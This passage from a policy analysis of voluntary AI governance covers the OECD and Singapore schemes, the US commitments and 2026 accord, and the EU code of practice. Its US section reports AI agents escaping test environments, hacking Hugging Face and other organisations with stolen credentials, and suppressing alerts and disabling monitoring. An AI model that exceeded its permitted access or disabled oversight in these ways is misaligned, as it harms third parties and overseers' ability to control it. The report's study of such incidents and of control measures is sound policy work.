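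Bogen and colleagues noticed that companies under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail, even though they had the staff to give more, and referred readers to documents they had published elsewhere. The study comes partly from the Brookings Institution, which receives unrestricted donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one co-author has since joined Amazon's cloud business. These connections do not seem to have softened the criticism much, since it applies to companies like these donors.

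Several participants told the OECD that writing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and had improved communication between engineers, lawyers and executives. This may be the questionnaire's most direct effect on safety, because a company that discovers it can't say who decides whether to release a model can then fix the problem. However, these organisations chose to take part, and the OECD did not measure whether their systems became safer.

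#### The argument over ranking

Participants strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, according to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*. They argued that a ranking would penalise honesty and discourage organisations from taking part. A company that admitted its incident procedure was weak could rank below one that did not disclose the same weakness.

This is a fair objection to scoring unverified reports, and the Cambridge researchers who scored the British policies in 2023 faced a similar difficulty. But without comparisons, companies gain less from being careful. Bogen and colleagues point out that outsiders may not notice when a company's practices are better than its competitors', which gives that company less reason to report at all. They also suspect that companies may resist comparison because it would expose gaps. Verifying a few important answers would help with both problems,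 but the OECD has no mandate to do this and, as far as its published procedures show, lacks the staff.

#### Who did not take part

Meta and Mistral AI belonged to the task force that advised on the questionnaire, according to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, but the OECD's list of reports included none from either company, or from xAI, as of 30 November 2026. These gaps are serious because Meta and Mistral have released powerful models that anyone can download and adapt, and the questionnaire would have been a natural place to explain how they assess the risks before release.

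When Bogen and colleagues did their study, fewer than half of the task force's 17 members had submitted a report. Some members were research institutes with little to report as developers, but Meta and Mistral are developers, and they hadn't answered the questions even though they had helped to shape them.

### Two answers about red-teaming

The OECD asked OpenAI and Anthropic to describe how they test whether a model is fit to move beyond development. The two leading developers treated the question differently in their reports.

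OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says that the company worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers before launching GPT-4o. Between them, they spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, and they had access to successive versions of the model for several months. The report also names outside organisations that had tested OpenAI's models, including the American and British AI safety institutes, and links to a document with further details.

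Anthropic (2025) answered by referring readers, in one sentence, to a section of its website. It answered most of the other questions the same way, and its whole report was ten pages long, including the questions.

OpenAI's answer is much better because it is informative and partly checkable. The outside testers could have objected if OpenAI had exaggerated their role. Still, OpenAI does not say how many serious problems the red-teamers found or what result would have stopped the launch. Other parts of its report are weaker. OpenAI used nearly the same passage to explain two different tasks, identifying risks and preventing biased training data.

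Anthropic's answer doesn't mean that its testing was worse. The company may have published more on its website than OpenAI put in its report, and updating one set of pages is easier than rewriting the same material for every questionnaire. But the OECD's copy preserves very little, whereas a full answer would have given the OECD a dated record. Anthropic's report refers repeatedly to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, so a reader who follows the links today may find the new policy instead of the one the 2025 report referred to.

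Readers cannot tell from even a detailed list of security measures whether they would contain a more capable model. In April 2025, OpenAI answered that it ran certain tests in secure environments with restricted access, logs and monitoring. Fifteen months later, it disclosed that its models had carried out attacks during testing. The 2025 answer may have been accurate when OpenAI wrote it, and its systems changed a great deal in between.

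### A new form and a second round

In May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire in Paris, aiming to attract more small companies and more organisations that use AI without developing models (OECD, 2026). Only 25 reports had been published in the first year. *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, an article in the French business magazine Alliancy, called this result modest for an initiative backed by the G7.

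The new form, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, has 31 numbered questions, many with further parts. Organisations first state whether they develop models, develop applications or use AI, and icons beside each question show which groups should answer it. Tick-boxes replace many of the open questions.

This should make the reports much easier to compare. A researcher can count how many developers use independent red-teaming, which was nearly impossible when one company wrote three paragraphs and another supplied a link. But ticking a box takes less thought than describing a practice, and the same box can cover very different amounts of work, such as a two-day independent red-teaming exercise and a six-month one.

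The OECD kept some written questions, and several go further than the old ones. Organisations must explain how they decide that a severe risk has become unreasonable. They must also say who has the authority to release a system, what evidence that person needs and which safeguards must be in place. Companies never had to provide this information under the Chinese commitments. An organisation without formal risk thresholds may describe its general decision process instead, so it can still give a vague answer.

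In another new question, the OECD asks organisations that develop or use AI agents whether they restrict the tools an agent can use, require human approval for sensitive actions, monitor its behaviour and keep logs. They can also tick "Not currently implemented", a sensible option because it lets a company admit a gap without inventing an answer. The form also lists security measures for test environments, including isolation from outside networks. The OECD published the form about two months before the July disclosures of attacks during testing made the security of test environments urgent.

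The second round was larger, with the OECD listing 35 reports published in 2026 by the end of November, up from 25 in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported again, and the Canadian developer Cohere reported for the first time. About half of the newcomers were French, including the Paris transport operator RATP, whereas no reports had come from France in 2025. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, which probably explains much of the rise in French participation and suggests that a government's encouragement can bring in participants even without the threat of a penalty.

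At least 15 of the 25 organisations from the first year reported again. Amazon, SoftBank and the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks were among those that did not, although the rules call for a new report every 12 months. Their old reports remain available, and readers have to check the dates to see that they are out of date.

In May the OECD said that more than 50 companies had pledged to complete the questionnaire. By the end of November, only about 45 different organisations had reported across both years, so at least a few pledges were still unmet. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, reports received by 1 September will be used in its next analysis. That will be the first chance to compare returning organisations' answers from two years, although the change of form will make some differences hard to interpret.

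### Singapore's pilot

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) regulates media and telecoms and also promotes the country's digital industry. In 2023 it set up the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that develops open-source tools for testing AI. The two launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025, the same month the OECD opened its questionnaire.

IMDA and the foundation paired 17 organisations that were deploying generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies. The deployers came from fields such as healthcare and finance. Their applications included chatbots that answer customers' questions and tools that summarise documents. Most of the applications used language models that another company had developed. Each pair identified the risks that mattered for the application, then designed and ran tests for them. The organisers published the main lessons in May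 2025.

Their first lesson was that which risks to test for depends on how the system is used. If a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' records, a summary that leaves out an allergy could kill someone, while a slightly rude sentence would do little harm. A general safety benchmark might catch the rudeness and miss the allergy, since it would not have been designed for patient records. The hospital's doctors know which omissions are dangerous, and the tester can turn that knowledge into a test.

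The pairs also found that suitable test data rarely existed. They had to create realistic questions, unusual cases and deliberate attacks, using both people and AI models. The quality of this data limits what a test can prove. If a chatbot answers 300 randomly chosen customer questions without a serious error, testers can be 95% confident that its true rate of serious errors is below about 1%. A chatbot that answers 10,000 questions a day could still make up to 100 serious errors in that time. If the 300 questions were easier than those customers ask, the 1% limit would not hold.

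The third lesson was to test intermediate steps as well as final answers. A chatbot that answers from company documents first searches for relevant passages and then writes a reply. If the reply is wrong, the search may have found the wrong passage or the model may have misread the right one. These faults need different repairs, but a tester who sees only the reply can't tell them apart. The deployer therefore has to give testers access to its system's internal steps, which is easier in a voluntary partnership than in a dispute with a regulator.

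The organisers' last main lesson concerned using one language model to grade another's answers. People can't read every answer in a large test, so testers need some automatic grading, but they have to check the grader against human judgement. Suppose an application gives 1,000 answers and 20 are bad. A grader that catches 90% of the bad answers and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones would flag 67 answers, only 18 of them bad, which would make the application look more than three times as faulty as it is.

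IMDA used these lessons in the Starter Kit, a guide to testing applications built on language models, and published a draft for comment at the same time as the results. The draft covers four common risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data and vulnerability to malicious prompts. The foundation's free testing software, Project Moonshot, can run many of the tests, so a small company can follow the guide without building its own tools. The problems that testers met in working applications were also a good starting point for the guide.

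In July 2025, IMDA and the foundation followed the pilot with a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, where deployers and testers can keep working together.

### What each method misses

The two methods mostly miss different problems. A company can describe an excellent safety organisation to the OECD and still release a carelessly made product, and the questionnaire will not reveal the problem. In Singapore, a company could pass a thorough test of one chatbot while a different department released an untested one that the tester had no reason to know about.

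A test result also goes out of date faster than a description of a committee. Most deployers rent their models from a large developer, which can update them at any time. An update may make a tested application better or worse, and the deployer may have to repeat the test to find out. The questionnaire's yearly schedule suits governance policies reasonably well, but it would be too infrequent for testing an application whose model changes every few months.

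Testing also takes more work than a questionnaire. The pilot needed almost as many testing companies as deployers, and each pair had to design its own tests, whereas the OECD can add another report to its website with very little work. A government could send a questionnaire to thousands of organisations, but it would have to choose which ones to test.

Singapore's pilot tested deployed applications, which is its most important limitation for frontier safety. A bank's chatbot may refuse every improper request because the bank has restricted it to questions about accounts. Those refusals show very little about whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power grid. Britain's AI Security Institute investigates such risks by testing the models themselves. Singapore's approach is better suited to finding everyday failures in applications used by hospitals, banks and shops, which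 know their own risks but may not know how to test for them.

Both schemes also depend on volunteers. The deployers in Singapore agreed to let outsiders examine their applications, and a company that suspected a serious fault could have stayed away. This makes the pilot a good source of testing methods but a poor guide to how safe AI applications are in general. The OECD's reports have the same bias, probably most of all because Meta, Mistral and xAI are missing from them.

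The obvious improvement is to attach test evidence to the questionnaire. Bogen and colleagues recommend that organisations state which parts of their reports have been independently audited, who audited them, when, and what they found. Readers could then tell which claims rest only on the organisation's word. The 2026 form does a small part of this by letting companies tick a box for independent red-teaming, indicate whether a national AI safety institute was involved, and link to published summaries of their test results. The secretariat will check that the links open, but not whether the results support the company's answers.

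## United States: White House commitments from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 the White House persuaded seven AI companies to sign a list of safety promises. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Britain asked the same seven for their safety policies a few months later. Eight more companies signed in September, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple joined in July 2024.

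The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* lists eight promises, shortened here:

1. Test major new models with internal and external red-teamers, who look for biological, chemical and cyber risks and for the ability to self-replicate, among other things.

2. Share information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.

3. Protect unreleased model weights against hackers and dishonest staff.

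4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.

5. Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, for instance with watermarks.

6. Publish reports on the capabilities and limits of important new models, including the safety tests that the company ran.

7. Research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

8. Use advanced AI to work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

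The scope changed between the two rounds. In July, the promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than GPT-4 and the industry's other leading models. A company like IBM could have released models for years without reaching that level. From September, the promises covered only models more powerful than the best one their own developer had made. This brought in weaker developers but still left out any model slightly less capable than its maker's flagship, even if far more people used it than the flagship.

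The companies intended the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". This made the commitments a stopgap and probably made companies more willing to sign, because they did not have to fear being bound later by both a commitment and a law on the same subject. But the text does not say who decides when a law covers enough of the same issues. A company could argue that a state law on safety reports had released it from all eight commitments, while a critic could argue that the law had released it from only one.

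The question remains mostly theoretical at the federal level, where no such regulation exists. President Trump's administration later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but did not undo the commitments that Biden's administration had obtained from companies, so on paper they remain in effect.

### What the companies could show

The White House created no procedure for checking whether companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) attempted an outside check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, dividing the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees have access.

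They then looked for evidence on each indicator for all 16 companies, which meant 480 decisions. A company earned one point if its own publications showed that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise. The researchers read blog posts, research papers, model documentation and safety policies, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. They stopped at the end of 2024 and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Companies therefore largely controlled their scores through what they chose to publish.

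The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, with 13% (four indicators). The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, and each scored at least 60%. Membership probably earned them some points directly, because two of the indicators concern a forum for sharing information.

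Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, or eight of the 48 available points (three indicators for each of 16 companies). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all eight. The other 11 companies, including Meta, Nvidia and IBM, scored zero.

A company could score zero because it protected its model weights poorly, or because it protected them well but preferred not to describe its defences to potential thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and point out that the signatories had not promised to publish their security practices. A zero may mean very little for some signatories, because they mostly don't develop models and have few weights to protect.

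The excuse is much weaker for commitments to publish. A company that released an important new model without a report on its limits broke the sixth commitment, whatever it knew internally. The same applies to part of the first commitment, because the companies agreed to describe their red-teaming in those reports. A low score on these two subjects is therefore better evidence of a broken promise than a low score on security.

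High scores also need careful interpretation. Reporting accounts for seven of the 30 indicators and weight security for three, so a company gains more points from thorough documentation than from securing its weights. The number of indicators for each topic follows the wording of the commitments, which is a fair way to measure compliance but doesn't reflect which risks are worse. A company could also earn points for work it would have done anyway.

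Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report on what they did about each promise, about six months after signing, to show whether commitments change anything. If the White House had asked for this as early as CAICT did, and published the answers under the companies' names, researchers would not have had to search hundreds of documents two years later.

### A testing centre that stopped publishing its results

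The main American state-affiliated technical body for AI safety is a small centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the Commerce Department. It began under Biden as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute early access to important new models, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI and Anthropic sign AI safety deals with US government*. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* calls the agreements the first of their kind between the government and industry.

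In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The administration made the centre the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing, with a focus on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. This role was narrower than Biden's officials had intended, but it still included the work that requires access to models.

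In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to let the government test powerful models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes this as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails. An executive order in June set up a voluntary review of models before release, and three days later OpenAI promised to take part, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI Commits to Pre-Release Federal Model Review Under June 2 Executive Order*. Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026) reports that by August the White House had also finished a voluntary framework for testing whether models could find software flaws or support sophisticated cyberattacks, and had invited OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic to discuss it.

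Meanwhile, the centre had unstable leadership and a small budget. A new director started in April 2026 and lost the job within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, became acting director as well (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

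It also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. In August, members of Congress began asking why. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) adds that OpenAI had by then called for more money and support for the centre. Companies rarely lobby for more funding for a body that tests them, but customers value a favourable result from a respected government tester, and a tester without powers is easier for companies to accept than a regulator.

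Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. Both effects are possible, but the centre's silence about its results is already a problem. The centre cannot fine anyone or delay a launch, so its strongest response to a bad result is to publish it. If it keeps the result private, a developer may still fix the fault, but customers won't know to ask about it.

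### The incidents of summer 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had hacked into another company without being instructed to. OpenAI had been testing two models, one of them unreleased, in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models found a way onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

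Other developers disclosed similar problems. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed an incident in which a model reached beyond its test environment.

The 2023 commitments focus on what a model might do after release and call for developers to test for dangerous abilities beforehand. In the Hugging Face incident, the harm began during testing. A company could have kept its promise to red-team a model for cyber capabilities and still attacked a third party's servers in the process, because none of the eight commitments requires it to contain the model during testing.

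On 16 October the NIST centre, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly published guidance on this gap. The guidance contains ten voluntary practices for developers who train or evaluate agents. By then the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

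National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains the central definition, that of a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. An agent that breaks into a server to help finish its task meets the definition, but one that obeys a command an attacker hid in a web page does not, because someone gave the instruction. The agencies also define a near-miss, which is useful because a company can learn from an agent that almost escaped without waiting for one to escape.

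The practical advice is for developers to give agents only the access they need, run them on single-use machines, and route all network traffic through a monitored gateway that permits only approved addresses. Developers should be able to cut an agent off quickly and should expect it to frequently find and exploit mistakes in their setup. According to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, after an incident they should confirm that they have contained the problem before letting agents resume work, and they should also notify the government.

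This is the same general kind of best-practice guidance as CAICT's, but its sources are clearer. CAISI drew on established procedures for cybersecurity incidents and on its own tests of frontier models, and members of a NIST consortium commented on the text. The centre can still produce useful work like this with an acting director and little money, but it has stopped publishing how particular models perform.

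### The accord of September 2026

The political response came first, on 29 September, when Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. All of these companies except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon had also signed the 2023 commitments but have not signed the accord.

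Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (whether they do what it intends) during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problem they find.
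- **An external auditor or evaluator.** This independent organisation assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the teams and the auditor, and see that the company deals with the problems.

If an agent in training starts probing computers outside the company, the internal controls should detect and stop it. If the alarm takes six hours to go off, the internal team should find out why. The auditor might then stage a similar escape to see whether the alarm now works, and the board committee would receive the results and press managers to finish the repair.

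The auditor would also have to consider whether the agent could switch off the alarm. As California's attorney general has since pointed out, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

In this example, the company would never have to tell the government, the public or the owner of the computers that its agent had probed them. Companies promised in 2023 to publish reports on their models, but the accord does not commit them to publish anything. It is stronger than the 2023 commitments on verification but weaker on disclosure. It is also narrower, and does not cover watermarks, discrimination or rewards for outsiders who report flaws.

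The signatories will also meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. If they do, the companies will do for themselves what CAICT does in China. The resulting standards should be practical to follow, but a developer with weak controls has no reason to propose one that it would fail.

The 2026 accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The companies add that they are committed to the measures whether or not anyone requires them. The 2023 signatories had assumed that regulation would come and replace their promises, while the 2026 signatories said only that it might. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves, so the companies had little reason to think that neglecting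 it would soon lead to a federal law.

#### Who audits, and against what?

Outside auditing is the accord's most important addition, because companies had mostly been judging their own work. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that banks, manufacturers and healthcare companies already rely on independent testing, because managers shouldn't be the only people who decide whether their own controls work. But the article also notes that the accord has no penalties, no federal agency to supervise compliance, no government certification and no technical standard for what an auditor must test.

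Companies can also choose different methods. Business Standard's *US AI accord* confirms that the text does not provide for a common auditor or a single way of testing. One company could hire a firm to spend months attacking its test environment, another could hire a firm to read its policies, and both could announce that an independent auditor had assessed their controls.

The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, sees an advantage in letting developers pick auditors who have no government licence. The government can't slow developers down by licensing too few auditors or the wrong ones, and audit methods can change as models do. This is a benefit in a field this young. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that no standard process yet exists for testing how safely agents act, even on tasks as simple as booking a flight. A checker who looks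 only at the final booking can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. A licence based on today's methods could therefore certify auditors in the wrong skills.

However, companies that choose their own auditors can choose lenient ones. A company that dislikes a report can hire someone else the next year, and the auditor knows it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. It is a good question, although Desai runs a firm that sells this kind of accredited assurance and would benefit if companies had to buy it. Under a modest rule, each company could publish what its auditor tested, how much access the auditor had and why any auditor left. This would help without requiring a licence.

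### What has happened since

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. Trump said the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

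The Force is the accord's closest equivalent to a government overseer, but its stated purpose is not to supervise companies. Its task is to coordinate federal work so that America keeps its lead in the technology, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* from the Czech news site iDNES.cz. In early November the administration still had not explained how it would monitor the companies. CAISSI would be the natural choice to examine the audits because it already tests frontier models, but it would need far more than $10 million a year to do this for six of the world's richest technology companies.

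OpenAI named its outside assessors in the middle of November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In its announcement, OpenAI said that the work supported its commitments under the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the tasks:

| Assessor | Work at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Examines whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
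| METR | Makes two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by rewarding good results) |
| Transluce | Looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Analyses models during training to help with debugging and alignment |

Assessors get much better access than a questionnaire provides. Depending on the task, they can see unreleased model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can question the engineers responsible. The work of Apollo and METR comes close to what the accord requires, because both will examine whether OpenAI's monitoring catches misbehaviour. Goodfire's work is closer to technical help, since it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings.

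OpenAI chose all four organisations and decides how much they see. Before OpenAI named them, the Associated Press observed that developers can limit evaluators' access or do without them. Public reports would offer some protection, because an organisation denied access could say so in its report.

On 3 December, officials from the Force met the signatories to discuss the accord and set its first deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports the White House's account of these deadlines. By 31 December 2026, companies will form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they will have minimum standards for those controls and "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

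The deadlines improve on the September text, which had no dates, by making part of the accord checkable for the first time. On 1 January a journalist can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and a company that cannot will look bad. But a company could meet every deadline with a small team, a sympathetic auditor and one short board meeting. It is also slightly odd that the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards against which they might judge the controls. This order could work well if the auditors help to improve the standards, or badly if they later have to assess rules they wrote. By early December no audit report under the accord was public.

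### Can consumer protection law enforce a promise?

The best argument that the accord has force comes from consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public. The Cato Institute argues that, because the signatories made their commitments publicly, the FTC might punish a company that breaks them. The government could then discipline bad actors without first writing detailed technical rules. Cato adds that audits would help courts distinguish an honest accident from recklessness.

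The argument is strongest for precise claims, such as an announcement that an independent auditor has assessed a company's controls. A promise of "robust" controls is much harder to enforce, and Cato itself asks which agency or document would decide what counts as robust. A company could also drop a promise openly, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, and it would be hard to show that the original promise was a lie.

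Penalties are also limited, because for a first deception the FTC usually obtains an order to stop and can seek fines only if the company then breaks that order. Federal officials would also have to decide to sue companies for breaking an agreement that the president had praised as self-policing.

Cato also worries that the government might do too much. The accord does not define what officials may do to a company that falls short, and they have other tools, such as the export controls they used against Anthropic's models. A vague promise combined with broad powers lets officials punish a company they dislike and overlook the same fault in one they favour. Cato adds that a new developer that never signed would have no commitment to break, and that small companies had no say in standards that courts may later apply to them.

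#### California's case against OpenAI

The state of California acted first, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He relies on two general laws that were not written for AI: the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair and unlawful business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the public.

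In the complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive, and that he wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

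A victory for California would show that a company's statements about safety can have legal consequences even when no AI law required it to make them. It would not show that the accord is enforceable, because the attack happened two months before the accord. The nuisance claim concerns what OpenAI did, so a developer that had promised nothing could face the same claim.

*California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that Bonta also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total would depend on how a court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the total would be $200,000, which is negligible for OpenAI. If the court instead counted each of a million misled customers, it would be $2.5 billion.

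According to the lawsuit, OpenAI officials told Bonta's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which the voluntary arrangements had not revealed. The state wanted details but got few. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI responded to subpoenas with publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. If Bonta's description is accurate, a legal demand can produce as little information as a voluntary request. But a judge can now order OpenAI to supply the rest, whereas the four companies that gave CAICT nothing faced no known consequence.

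Because consumer law punishes misleading statements, a cautious lawyer may advise a developer to say less about safety, or to replace the engineers' number with "we take safety seriously". A state that wants companies to publish precise safety information may eventually have to require it.

### How well does the accord work as governance?

The accord can be judged by whether it meets the requirements for legitimate authority. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) sets six such requirements, drawn from political theory, and grades AI governance arrangements on each as strong, adequate, strained or failing. An arrangement is failing on a requirement if it does not meet the core of it and has no working mechanism for doing so. Of the six arrangements in Rost's sample, voluntary commitments by frontier developers have the weakest institutional design.

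On the accord's own terms, without counting other law, the grades in December 2026 would look roughly like this:

| Test | Question | Grade for the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do decision-makers give public reasons that those affected could accept? | Strained: the promises are public, but the reports go to company boards |
| Accountability | Can an independent body get information, demand explanations and impose consequences? | Failing: the auditor can do the first two at most |
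| Corrigibility | Can outsiders correct or halt an AI system? | Failing: the auditor and the government can only advise |
| Non-domination | Can affected people challenge decisions? | Failing: a company in Hugging Face's position has no role |
| Subsidiarity | Does authority sit at the lowest level that works? | Strained: developers know their systems best, but have let agents escape |
| Resilience | Does the arrangement survive the failure of one part? | Strained: the four layers overlap, but the company controls or pays for all of them |

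The accord fails three of the six tests, so it is a slight exaggeration to say it fails most of them. The result also depends heavily on ignoring other law. A court can order OpenAI to change its practices, an injured company can sue, and federal officials can restrict a model through export controls. Counting these would probably raise all three failing grades to strained. But the higher grades would be due to binding law, and a developer that had never signed the accord would get the same grades on those tests.

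Rost acknowledges that one analyst's grades need checking by others, which is also true here. The tests also measure whether an arrangement has legitimate authority, not whether it prevents accidents. A company could do badly on all six and still keep every agent inside its test environment. Counting control incidents at each developer before and after the accord would give more direct evidence of its effect on safety. For now, CAISSI's guidance only recommends that developers report such incidents to the government.

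## European Union: a voluntary code backed by the AI Act

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Three weeks earlier, the European Commission had published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out one way to meet those rules.

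### The duty and the code

All developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also deal with risks of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

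The code follows the same division. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters apply to all developers, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few whose models carry systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, which reduces their paperwork and gives them more legal certainty.

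A developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance by what the Commission calls "alternative adequate means". xAI, for instance, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, but the Act still requires it to have a copyright policy. It has to write that policy without relying on the code and persuade the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, that the policy is adequate. Signatories should find it easier to show compliance, because the AI Office can compare their conduct with a text both sides already know. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) promises that enforcement will focus on whether signatories follow the code.

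Signing does not give a company complete protection. The final text, reproduced on an unofficial website (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*), says that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Office could therefore find that a company had broken the Act even if it had kept every promise in the code. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the code creates no legal duties of its own. This means the Office could not fine a company for breaking a promise that went further than the Act.

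### Who wrote it

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with comments from more than 1,000 companies, academics, safety researchers, copyright holders and campaign groups, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority. Chairs and vice-chairs led working groups on different subjects, such as transparency, which Nuria Oliver chaired with Rishi Bommasani as vice-chair. The experts produced three drafts before the final version, and publication slipped from May to July 2025. Companies then had three weeks to study the text before their legal duties began, according to Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

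Independent experts wrote the EU code, and developers could comment on each draft. In China, by contrast, Baidu, DeepSeek and other developers are among the official drafters of the safety standard for generative AI. The EU process probably reduced the companies' influence without removing it, since a large developer can pay lawyers to review three drafts and a small charity usually can't.

One dispute during the drafting was over which risks count. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), sent in March to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, insisted that risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy were the core of what developers must assess. Its signatories pointed out that the Act's definition of systemic risk covers harm to "society as a whole". They worried about harms such as models restricting freedom of information or spreading illegal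 content. A company could test thoroughly whether its model helps people make biological weapons without checking for either problem. The Commission's 2026 list of risks includes threats to fundamental rights.

### The safety and security chapter

The chapter contains ten commitments. A developer preparing a new frontier model would go through roughly these steps:

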